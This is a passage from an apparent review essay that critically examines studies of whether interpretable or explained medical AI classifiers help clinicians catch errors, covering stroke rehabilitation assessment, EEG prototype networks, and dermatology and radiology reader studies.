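Pretraining does not guarantee such a gain. In *Beyond the Clinic* (2025), simple daily summaries of wearable data predicted all ten health outcomes better than MOMENT, a general-purpose time-series model. The average difference in AUROC was 4.4% with wearable data alone. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behavioural quantities, rather than low-level signals, from 162,000 people. It performed well on many of 57 health tasks, and better still when combined with a model of the raw signals, so the two sources contained complementary information.

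The amount of detail in the data seems to explain part of this pattern. When Schuetz and colleagues gave LSM-2 hourly instead of minute-by-minute data and trained it on fewer participants, its overall advantage over the linear model fell from 16.6% to 4.5%. They attribute most of the loss to the coarser data. Networks trained on detailed signals do best when their training data include the same kind of recordings from thousands of people and when nobody has identified the relevant pattern, as with blood tests. Hand-made features do best when there are few patients, as in many rehabilitation datasets, when the pretrained model does not suit the signal, or when the outcome depends on quantities clinicians already measure.

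None of these comparisons shows how well the classifiers would work in a new clinic. Schuetz and colleagues' data came from 92 models of phone and watch, and they did not test whether their classifiers used the device or recording date as a shortcut. Detailed signals give a network more possible shortcuts to learn, though hand-made features can contain the same clues.

A small loss of accuracy can also be worth accepting if it makes errors easier to catch. The clinician in the earlier example, who accepts 90% of a system's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, makes 84% of decisions correctly with a black box that is right in 80% of cases. With a readable model that is right in 78% of cases, the clinician would do equally well by accepting about 37% of the wrong outputs, provided that acceptance of right ones did not fall. A small improvement in catching errors would therefore make up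 for the two points of lost accuracy, but if being able to follow the model does not help clinicians notice more errors, the loss brings no benefit.

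## Tests with therapists and EEG readers

Researchers need clinicians, recordings and a fair number of wrong classifications to test whether clinicians who can follow how a classifier reaches its outputs notice more of its errors (premise 4) and make better decisions (premise 5). The computer scientist Min Hun Lee has run a series of these experiments with therapists who assess stroke patients. Another group has tested a partly interpretable classifier with hospital staff who are not EEG specialists.

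### How the stroke system scores a movement

Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) extended their 2020 system in *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*. The 2020 system uses joint angles and speeds from a depth camera to judge range of motion, smoothness and compensation. The data came from 15 stroke survivors and 11 healthy people, who brought a cup to the mouth, reached for a light switch and moved a cane forward.

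Therapists have no time to study dozens of features for every movement, so the researchers trained a network to select the most useful ones for each patient. During training, the network loses 0.01 points for every feature it uses and 1 point for a wrong judgement, so using another feature improves its score only if that lowers the chance of an error by more than one percentage point. The screen shows the three most informative features on a chart that compares the affected arm with the unaffected one. Therapists had said in interviews that there is no single standard of normal movement after a stroke, so they look at the unaffected side first to decide what to expect from each patient.

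Two therapists who reviewed an early version could not understand the feature names. Lee and colleagues explained what each feature measured and asked the therapists what they would call it. "Normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "leaning trunk to the side". So even a physically meaningful feature may need a plainer name before a clinician can use it.

The 2021 system also contains 15 if-then rules that the researchers drew up from interviews with two therapists. One rule says that a patient has reached far enough with the cup if the wrist gets at least as high as the top of the spine. A therapist can add a rule for one patient, remove it or change its threshold, and can use the value from the unaffected arm as the threshold. The system combines *n* rules into one score:

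score = (1/*n*) × the sum of min(value / threshold, 1)

The min function stops a very good value from counting as more than 1. The researchers give three values for a patient whose range of motion the system judged incorrect. If the unaffected arm supplies the thresholds, the formula gives:

| Feature (maximum) | Affected arm | Unaffected arm | min(value / threshold, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target position | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
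| Elbow flexion | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Elbow trajectory to head | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.77** |

The value for reaching the target is only about a third of that for the other arm, yet the score of 0.77 suggests a fairly good movement because it averages this low ratio with two high ones. A patient who bends the elbow well but never gets the cup to the mouth has failed the task. Using the lowest of the three ratios as the score would give 0.34. Showing therapists all three ratios would also let them spot the problem, which they can't do from the mean alone.

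The formula also treats larger values as better. This works for reaching, but a feature such as trunk lean would have to be reversed first. The values on the chart seem to be rescaled, since an elbow flexion of 1.00 is not in degrees. A therapist can compare the two arms but cannot check the values with a goniometer.

### Accuracy by type of model

The researchers tested each model on patients it had not trained on and measured its agreement with one therapist's labels. The table shows the average F1-score over the three exercises, with figures from both papers.

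| Model | F1-score |
|---|---|
| Therapists' 15 rules | 0.58 |
| Linear regression | 0.70 |
| Decision tree | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine | 0.72 |
| Neural network, selected features | 0.81 |
| Neural network, all features | 0.83 |
| Neural network with selected features, plus the rules | 0.83 |
| *A second therapist* | *0.79* |

These results count against Rudin's view that readable models usually do about as well as neural networks on meaningful features. The decision trees had at most five levels, so a therapist could have followed them, but they scored 0.13 lower than the full neural network. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose each model's settings. They report the settings that scored best on the left-out patients, and they tried many more settings for the neural network than for the trees. With only 15 patients, the best of many settings can score well partly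 by chance.

The rules did worst, but therapists could improve them. Five therapists each reviewed three patients and made about nine changes per patient, mostly by adding features. The rules' F1-score rose from 0.58 to 0.76, and the combined model's rose from 0.83 to 0.91. However, the researchers measured the improvement on the same patients whose rules the therapists had just adjusted. The screen also showed the therapists how much a change would help, for instance that including a feature would raise performance by 17%. The results show that therapists can improve a readable model, which they could not do with a neural network alone, but not how well the improved model would assess the same patient a month later.

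### Seven therapists and three displays

To test how the display affects therapists, the researchers recruited seven from four rehabilitation centres, with one to 21 years of experience in stroke care. Each therapist assessed 15 videos with each of three displays. One showed only the video, another added the system's predicted scores, and the third added the scores and an analysis of the movement. The analysis consisted of still images of the key moments, graphs of how the joints moved, and the three features.

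| | Video only | Video and scores | Video, scores and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between therapists (F1-score) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Trust in the information (out of 7) | 4.60 | 3.83 | 4.73 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.06 | 4.55 | 5.73 |
| Seconds per assessment | 79 | 98 | 95 |
| Seconds spent on the video | 79 | 82 | 47 |

The increase in agreement from 0.66 to 0.71 was statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues present it as the main benefit of the full display. But agreement had already reached 0.69 when therapists saw only the predicted scores. The further rise to 0.71 was not significant (p = 0.19), so the study does not establish that the full display improved agreement more than the scores alone.

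As premises 2 and 3 predict, therapists trusted scores without reasons least, and their trust recovered when the reasons appeared. These differences were not significant either, and a sample of seven people is too small to be conclusive. The 2020 paper nevertheless concludes that the analysis increases trust. Therapists did find the full display significantly more useful than the scores alone.

Therapists can also agree more without being more accurate. Suppose a patient compensates and four of seven therapists notice this on the video, so nine of the 21 possible pairs of therapists agree. The system then wrongly predicts "no compensation", and two of the four change their minds. Now 11 pairs agree, but only two therapists are right. Showing everyone the same prediction will tend to bring their answers together, even if the prediction is wrong. The researchers describe their results as support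 for more accurate decisions, but they did not report whether the display brought the therapists' scores closer to an independent assessment.

With the full display, therapists watched the video for 47 seconds instead of 79, and one said she had started to replay it less and rely more on the analysis. This saves effort, but therapists need the video to see when the camera has misplaced a joint.

The best evidence for premise 4 in this study comes from a therapist who disagreed with the system's prediction for a patient who leaned to the side. The therapist noticed that sideways lean was missing from the features on the screen, which helped explain the error. Therapists also learned that the system judged range of motion better than compensation, and said they adjusted their trust accordingly. But a missing feature can also make clinicians doubt a correct output, as it did for several classifications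 when gait specialists looked at Rind and colleagues' maps. This study did not count how often missing features helped therapists catch wrong outputs and how often they made therapists doubt right ones, so it can't establish whether the cue helps overall.

### Can therapists predict what the system will do?

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output roughly. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, tested this in interviews with 12 health professionals, most of them stroke therapists, and four students. After explaining how the system learns from features such as elbow flexion, they showed each participant the features of a new case and asked them to predict the system's three outputs: whether the range of motion was full, whether the movement was smooth and whether the patient compensated.

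Three of the 16 participants got all three answers right, nine got two, two got one and two got none. In total, 29 of 48 answers were correct, compared with about 24 expected from guessing between two options. The participants were new to the system and saw only one case, so practice might have improved their results. But the features had clinical names and most participants treated stroke patients professionally, so recognising the inputs was apparently not enough to predict how a neural network would use them.

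Many interview participants found it hard to interpret an F1-score. They preferred to get to know such a system through a comparison with how often therapists agree with each other and a trial period in which they could watch it work. Most of those who named a minimum accuracy wanted 80% to 90%. One speech therapist would accept 70% to 80% from a system used for reference but wanted at least 95% from one that worked independently.

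The therapists ranked three kinds of explanation for use in real decisions: important features, similar past cases and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals came last by a small margin. In the tutorial's example of a counterfactual, the system would no longer report compensation if the patient's backward lean fell to 0.35. One participant liked this because it resembled a treatment goal. Others found counterfactuals hard to understand or could not see how to use them to check an output.

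### What happens when the output is wrong

An experiment the year before had tested counterfactuals on people's decisions. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, had seven therapists and ten laypeople assess stroke patients' movements with help from an AI whose outputs were sometimes wrong. Both groups did better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their F1-scores fell by the following number of points out of 100:

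| | Important features | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with explanations that showed important features, perhaps because people had to think about what would have made the output different. Clinical experience made a bigger difference than the type of explanation, with the therapists losing 9 to 11 points less than the laypeople.

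The feature explanations are more troubling for premise 4. They named quantities that therapists understand, yet the therapists still followed wrong outputs often enough to lose 8.6 points. Even with counterfactuals, they did slightly worse when the AI was wrong. Therapists later ranked the most useful kind of explanation in this experiment last, so clinicians' preferences may be a poor guide to what protects them from errors.

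Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tried to prevent therapists from over-relying on AI before they began making decisions with it. Sixteen therapists assessed patients bringing a cup to the mouth. In both conditions, they saw the three most important features with each AI output. In one condition, they could first explore similar movements from the training data, see how well the AI had done on them and check how far therapists had agreed. Each therapist judged eight cases per condition, first alone and then with the AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them.

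| F1-score, alone → with AI | Features only | Examples first, then features |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| AI wrong | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| All cases | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |

In both conditions, the therapists did worse overall with the AI than alone. The researchers emphasise that wrong outputs lowered their scores by 7 points after the examples, compared with 11 in the other condition. Differences between the cases or chance could easily account for this four-point improvement, because the therapists' scores on these cases already differed by 7 points between the conditions before they saw any AI output (79 and 86).

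With the examples, the benefit when the AI was right was also smaller, 1 point instead of 4. The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 80% of its outputs were right, the features alone would change the score by about 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 11 = +1.0 points, and the version with examples by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.6. These figures are rough because F1-scores do not average exactly like this, but they suggest that the version with examples, which looks safer in a test with half the outputs wrong, might be no better in a clinic.

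The researchers also counted individual decisions. The therapists made the right decision 88.9% of the time with features only and 89.6% with the examples, a difference of about one decision in 140. These counts imply that therapists rejected almost nine in ten wrong outputs, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in F1-score from 79 to 68. Assessments took 45 seconds on average after the examples and 60 seconds without them.

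### Showing how sure the system is

Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, studied whether a better measure of the AI's confidence would help people decide when to follow it. The 27 participants analysed were nine therapists with more than a year of stroke experience and 18 other health workers or students. In each condition, they judged 14 cases, ten of which the AI got right. One condition gave the AI's confidence as an ordinary probability. The other used a confidence measure based on distance and showed the movement on a map among similar cases. Both conditions included the three important features, so the study cannot show whether the features helped.

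The distance method works as follows:

1. The network turns each movement into a list of numbers, which the program treats as a point in space. The centre of a class is the average position of its training examples.
2. The program measures the distance *d* from a new movement to each centre and computes 1 − *d*/*d*ₘₐₓ, where *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest distance observed. If the distances to "normal" and "compensation" are 2 and 6 and the largest is 8, this gives 0.75 and 0.25.
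3. It raises *e* to each of these numbers and divides by the total. The confidence in "normal" is *e*^0.75 / (*e*^0.75 + *e*^0.25) = 0.62.

With two classes, this confidence cannot exceed 0.73, which it reaches when a movement is exactly at the centre of one class and as far as possible from the other. A therapist should therefore not read 0.62 as a 62% chance that the AI is right.

This ceiling also makes the evidence for the method harder to interpret. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and replaced the AI's output with a therapist's label whenever the confidence was below the threshold. Averaged over the thresholds, the F1-score was 93.6% with distance-based confidence and 82.9% with ordinary probabilities. But at every threshold above the ceiling, all cases go to the therapist, whose labels count as correct by definition. A method that never gives high confidence would raise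 its average this way even if it were bad at telling easy cases from hard ones.

In the experiment itself, participants made the right decision in 74.3% of cases with the distance display and 66.1% with the ordinary one. This is the paper's main result, but about half of the gap existed before the AI had any influence:

| Right decisions, alone → with AI | Ordinary probability | Distance and similar cases |
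|---|---|---|
| All participants | 67% → 66% | 71% → 74% |
| Therapists | 71% → 70% | 80% → 78% |

The therapists did slightly worse with the AI in both conditions. Their lead of about 8 points with the distance display was no larger than their 9-point lead when working alone. The less experienced participants improved from 66% to 72% with the distance display. This makes sense because the AI was right in 71% of cases, so it could help people who were right less often. A therapist who was right 80% of the time could gain only by recognising which disagreements were the AI's mistakes, and neither display enabled the therapists to do this well enough.

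The participants' preferences did not match their results. Eleven preferred the ordinary probability, nine preferred the distance display and seven had no preference. Some liked the probability because a single number was quicker to read.

### Comparing an EEG with stored cases

Specialists can read an EEG trace by eye, so developers can explain an output by showing a recording that looks the same. Barnett, Guo and colleagues, including Rudin as one of the senior researchers, used this idea for intensive care patients in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022).

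The ProtoPMed-EEG system sorts 50-second EEG recordings into six classes. One is seizures, and four are patterns that can resemble seizures and may also harm the brain. These patterns are either sharp waves that recur at intervals or slow rhythmic waves, and each type can occur on one side of the head or both. The sixth class is everything else. The boundaries between classes are blurred, and pairs of the 124 people who labelled the data agreed only 52% of the time. The researchers used the majority vote as the correct label.

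The system is a prototype network, which classifies a new case by comparing it with a small set of stored ones:

1. A neural network turns the recording into 1,275 numbers.
2. The system compares these with the numbers for 45 stored recordings, called prototypes. The similarity is 64 times the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so identical lists score 64 and unrelated ones 0.
3. Each prototype has a connection to every class, which starts at +1 for its own class and −1 for the others and then changes a little in training. The system multiplies similarity by connection and adds up the results for each class.
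4. The class with the highest total is the output.

There are five prototypes for each class and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes, to represent recordings that fall between two patterns. In a simplified, invented example with three prototypes and two classes, the calculation might look like this:

| Prototype | Similarity | Added to "seizure" | Added to "periodic waves" |
|---|---|---|---|
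| Seizure | 40 | +40 | −40 |
| Periodic waves | 30 | −30 | +30 |
| Between the two | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| **Total** | | **+60** | **+40** |

Every prototype is a real patient recording labelled by at least 20 people. So if the output is "seizure", for example, a doctor can look at the new trace beside the prototype and disagree with the comparison.

Such explanations match the model's reasoning perfectly, as the researchers say, but only from step 2 onwards. The 1,275 numbers come from an ordinary neural network, and nobody can see why it places two recordings close together. The recordings might share the same interval between sharp waves or the same interference from a loose electrode. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have to infer which qualities count. ProtoPMed-EEG is therefore a readable final stage on top of a black box, much like a classifier that uses joint angles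 from a pose estimator. Unlike a joint angle, however, a score such as "similarity 50" has no unit and does not correspond to a named quantity.

### Accuracy against the black box and at another hospital

The researchers compared ProtoPMed-EEG with SPaRCNet, an existing black-box network for the same task. On 35,740 recordings from patients outside the training set, ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUROC of 0.91 and SPaRCNet had 0.89. They report this as a clear win for the interpretable model, but there are reasons for caution.

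The 35,740 recordings came from only 761 patients, about 47 each, and recordings from one patient resemble each other. When the researchers drew random samples of patients instead of recordings, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher overall AUROC in only 77% of the samples, which is not strong evidence of a real difference. ProtoPMed-EEG also started from SPaRCNet's trained weights, received additional training, and used 50 seconds of signal, while SPaRCNet was designed for 10. Any of these advantages could explain the 0.02 difference in AUROC. The results do support the more modest claim that making the final stage readable did not reduce accuracy.

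Seizures were harder than most of the other classes. Of the ten test recordings that the network placed closest to each seizure, on average only 31% were also seizures. This was better than SPaRCNet's 23%, and seizures were rare in the data. But the explanation depends on similar recordings having the same label, and most of the recordings closest to seizures, the most urgent pattern, had a different one.

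The team also tested the system on 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at another Boston hospital, where the average AUROC was 0.85. The labels there came from ten experts instead of 124, which may explain part of the fall from 0.91. Barnett and colleagues do not report how SPaRCNet performed on these patients, so we cannot tell whether the prototypes made the system more robust in a new hospital.

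### Eight users with and without the system

Thirteen people agreed or were invited to try the system, and eight completed both parts of the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. When they used the AI, they saw the probability it assigned to each class and one prototype for comparison.

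Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. Everyone improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Average decision time also rose, from 25 seconds to 32, perhaps because users were comparing the two traces or because there was more on the screen.

This gain is much larger than any in the stroke experiments, but it does not show that the prototypes helped. The study only compared working with the AI to working without it. Nobody saw the probabilities without a prototype, or the outputs of SPaRCNet, so the whole gain could have come from following the predictions. If the AI was right on 80% of these recordings, a user who scores 47% alone and blindly copies the AI on 73% of the recordings would score 0.73 × 80 + 0.27 × 47 = 71%. The researchers do not report the AI's accuracy on the 100 recordings, or how often users rejected its wrong outputs, which is the subject of premise 4.

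The recordings also made the task easier than real work, because the experts largely agreed on all 100 and the six classes were equally common. In intensive care, many recordings are ambiguous. The main novelty of the design was its prototypes for in-between patterns, which were of little use in this test.

All seven survey respondents felt they had become better at recognising the patterns after the session with AI, while only three felt this after the session without it. The individual results show little sign of lasting improvement. The three users who had the AI first scored 49% on average when they worked without it two weeks later, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used it.

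## Tests with doctors in other specialties

The experiments with stroke therapists and EEG readers had at most 27 participants each, too few to show reliably whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Researchers have run larger experiments with doctors who read photographs, X-rays and scans. These doctors can check a classifier's output against the image itself. The results therefore apply better to signals that clinicians can read themselves, such as ECGs for cardiologists, than to wrist recordings, which therapists can't check this way.

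### What the reviews counted

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten experiments on whether explanations change clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, and the other five showed no effect or a mixed one.

Many more studies have appeared since. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The table shows how many of these studies measured each outcome directly, for instance with a rating scale or a test of accuracy.

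| Effect of explanations on | Better | Mixed | None | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong outputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, which seems to support premise 5 well. But only six studies set out to test premise 4, that clinicians who can follow a system reject its wrong outputs, and two of those six found a benefit.

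The larger counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% to have a high risk of bias. A count gives every study the same weight, so an improvement among four readers counts as much as a null result from 45 emergency physicians. In that emergency study, one of the few tests during real clinical work, the physicians saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19, with heat maps, and did not change their diagnoses.

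These studies mostly measured trust through clinicians' answers to questionnaires, and 21 of the 51 did not measure whether explanations changed what clinicians did. Clinicians can also overestimate their own understanding, as ophthalmologists often did when researchers tested 27 of them on six kinds of AI output.

The choice of baseline causes another problem. To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the same AI without an explanation. Many compared it with no AI at all, and the review counts both kinds of study together. One of its examples of improved decisions is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions:

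| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and relevance map | 88.5% |

The total gain was 6 percentage points, of which 5.2 came from the prediction. The remaining 0.8 points were not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were incorrect.

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and counterfactuals work better than heat maps. Their best evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which counterfactuals beat two kinds of relevance map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. They note that these participants were not experts. The two studies in which readers better resisted wrong outputs had 10 and 16 readers. One gave readers the arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases before they decided. Both formats make the reader compare alternatives, which may well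 help, but 26 readers are too few to establish that.

A larger experiment tested heat maps with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with added figures reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but leaves it out of its counts because people had designed the explanations by hand.

The review excludes time-series data, so none of its 51 studies tested explanations of a recorded signal.

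### Skin diagnoses by 153 primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these weaknesses. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The researchers recruited 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, and showed each of them 12 photographs of skin conditions. The physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's diagnosis would be right about 79% of the time.

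Each physician saw one of four displays:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map of the regions that contributed to the diagnosis
- similar images that had the same label as the AI's diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

About half of the physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered each case with it hidden.

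Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The gain was largest (25.8 points) when the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation and smallest (17.7 points) when it gave a written explanation.

The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment does not show that written explanations do harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse than the diagnosis alone to 4.4 points better. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely. If premise 5 held for this kind of explanation, the physicians who received explanations should have done better than those who received none.

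However, a language model's explanation is a doubtful test of whether physicians could follow the classifier. A separate neural network made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then gave reasons for it. Those reasons may be plausible, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they reflect how the network reached its diagnosis.

### Why wrong outputs seemed to do little damage

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu adds that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

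At least part of the result has a simpler explanation, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, the score stays the same. Accuracy therefore does not show how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, which the researchers would need to count directly.

The same problem affects the researchers' measure of deference. They call participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each of these cases. The chance of getting none of them right is 0.885² = 0.78 with two cases and 0.885³ = 0.69 with three. Roughly three-quarters of such physicians could therefore count as deferential without deferring to the AI. This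 may also partly explain why physicians classed as deferential had lower scores before they saw the AI.

The comparison with 320 medical students is more useful, because they had the same task. More of them were deferential by this measure, and they relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. So experience probably offers some protection, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Confidence, and seeing the AI's answer first

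Written explanations did have one advantage, in that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the two without AI, so a confident physician was hardly more likely to be right than an unsure one. With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. The match stayed close even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made it worse.

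A physician who feels unsure about the cases they are likely to get wrong could refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if the physician's first diagnosis is no better. The experiment did not include referral, so this possible benefit remains untested.

The order of presentation made no clear difference to final accuracy. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to about four people. The measure also has the flaw described above. The difference is therefore a reason for caution rather than an established effect, although Xu and colleagues also report that showing the AI's answer first led to worse results when that answer was wrong.

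They recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would take little extra effort for a therapist who is already watching the patient. In several of the stroke experiments, the therapists judged each movement alone before seeing the output, so over-reliance could be worse than those experiments suggest in a clinic where the score appears on the screen as soon as the patient puts the cup down.

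### Laypeople followed the most persuasive display

Xu and colleagues also asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
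|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display in the table helped more than the one above it when the AI was right, but also hurt more when the AI was wrong. According to premise 4, an explanation should increase the help and reduce the harm. These explanations may simply have made people follow the AI more often.

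Doctors' accuracy still rose overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, adding a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The explanation therefore raises average accuracy only if the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time. A classifier that has learned a shortcut can fall below that level in a new setting without any warning to its users.

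These results don't transfer directly to physicians, who had a harder task with many possible answers. They are more relevant to wearable devices, because a patient at home is often the first person to read an alert from a watch. A fluent explanation could make a false alarm more frightening, or give the patient more false reassurance when the watch misses a problem.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

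*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment with language models, which had a more favourable result. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three each received a different form of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

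| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

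But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, which would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who followed its advice by 5 percentage points. The radiologists' gains rose in the same order as GPT-4's accuracy. The reasoning may also have helped, since the advantage over the plain diagnosis was 7.2 points, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, that advantage was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081).

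Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasoning by removing it from the step-by-step answers for half of the radiologists and keeping the diagnoses the same. The stroke experiments that compared different explanations of one model's outputs came closer to this design, but with far fewer people.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

In imaging, the nearest equivalent to a classifier that reports "the trunk moved 12 centimetres" is a system that names the signs a specialist already looks for. Heat maps and language models' accounts are less similar. Dermatologists judge a mole partly by its asymmetry, border and colours. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that detects such characteristics. Dermatologists had marked them on the training images, and the system displays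 each one it finds as text and shows where it found it.

The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness of heat maps, which mark a region but don't show what the network responded to in it. Doctors have less to guess when the display names a feature, such as an irregular border.

In a three-phase study, dermatologists diagnosed without AI, then with a conventional AI, then with the explainable one. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* gives the number of participants as 116. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system were both significantly higher with explanations than with the conventional AI. The study also measured accuracy, but it does not report that explanations improved it over conventional AI.

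Greater confidence without a matching gain in accuracy is not obviously good. Dermatologists who become surer of their correct diagnoses may hesitate less over patients who need surgery, but if they become equally sure of their wrong diagnoses, they will seek fewer second opinions when these would help.

The team then tested whether explanations improved accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas, first with a plain AI and then with one that explained its diagnoses. A camera or eye tracker recorded where they looked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four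 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

All of the dermatologists used the plain AI first, then saw the same 16 images again with explanations. Seeing the images a second time could have improved their accuracy even without the explanations. The study had no group that used the plain AI both times, so it can't separate the two effects. The effect of the explanations could be smaller than 2.8 points, or zero.

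In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort. Premise 4 depends on this effort, because a doctor has to stop and look to catch an error. But Ud Din and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to relevance maps when the AI's advice was unsafe. Doctors may therefore look harder when they already disagree with the AI, but not when its advice is unsafe.

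The 2025 classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary network on images from outside the training source (76.9% against 77.1%). The team had added an extra output layer and trained it on images with and without marked characteristics to make the classifier work better on new images. The diagnosis may therefore draw on more than the characteristics in the explanation, as it can in a leaky concept bottleneck.

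Small studies of prostate scans also favour explanations in clinical terms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists found relevance maps hard to understand and of little use. In a separate study, seven radiologists who worked with named concepts reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately. The two studies differed in participants and design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

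The melanoma studies offer some encouragement for sensor data, because clinicians like explanations in their own vocabulary and feel more confident with them. But any gain in accuracy was small, even though a dermatologist can check "irregular border" against the image in a second or two. A therapist who reads "trunk leaned forward" has to find the right moment in a video, if one was recorded, and is likely to check less often.

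### A biased model and its heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of whether explanations expose a faulty model. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each patient. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heat maps on the patient's chest X-ray as explanations.

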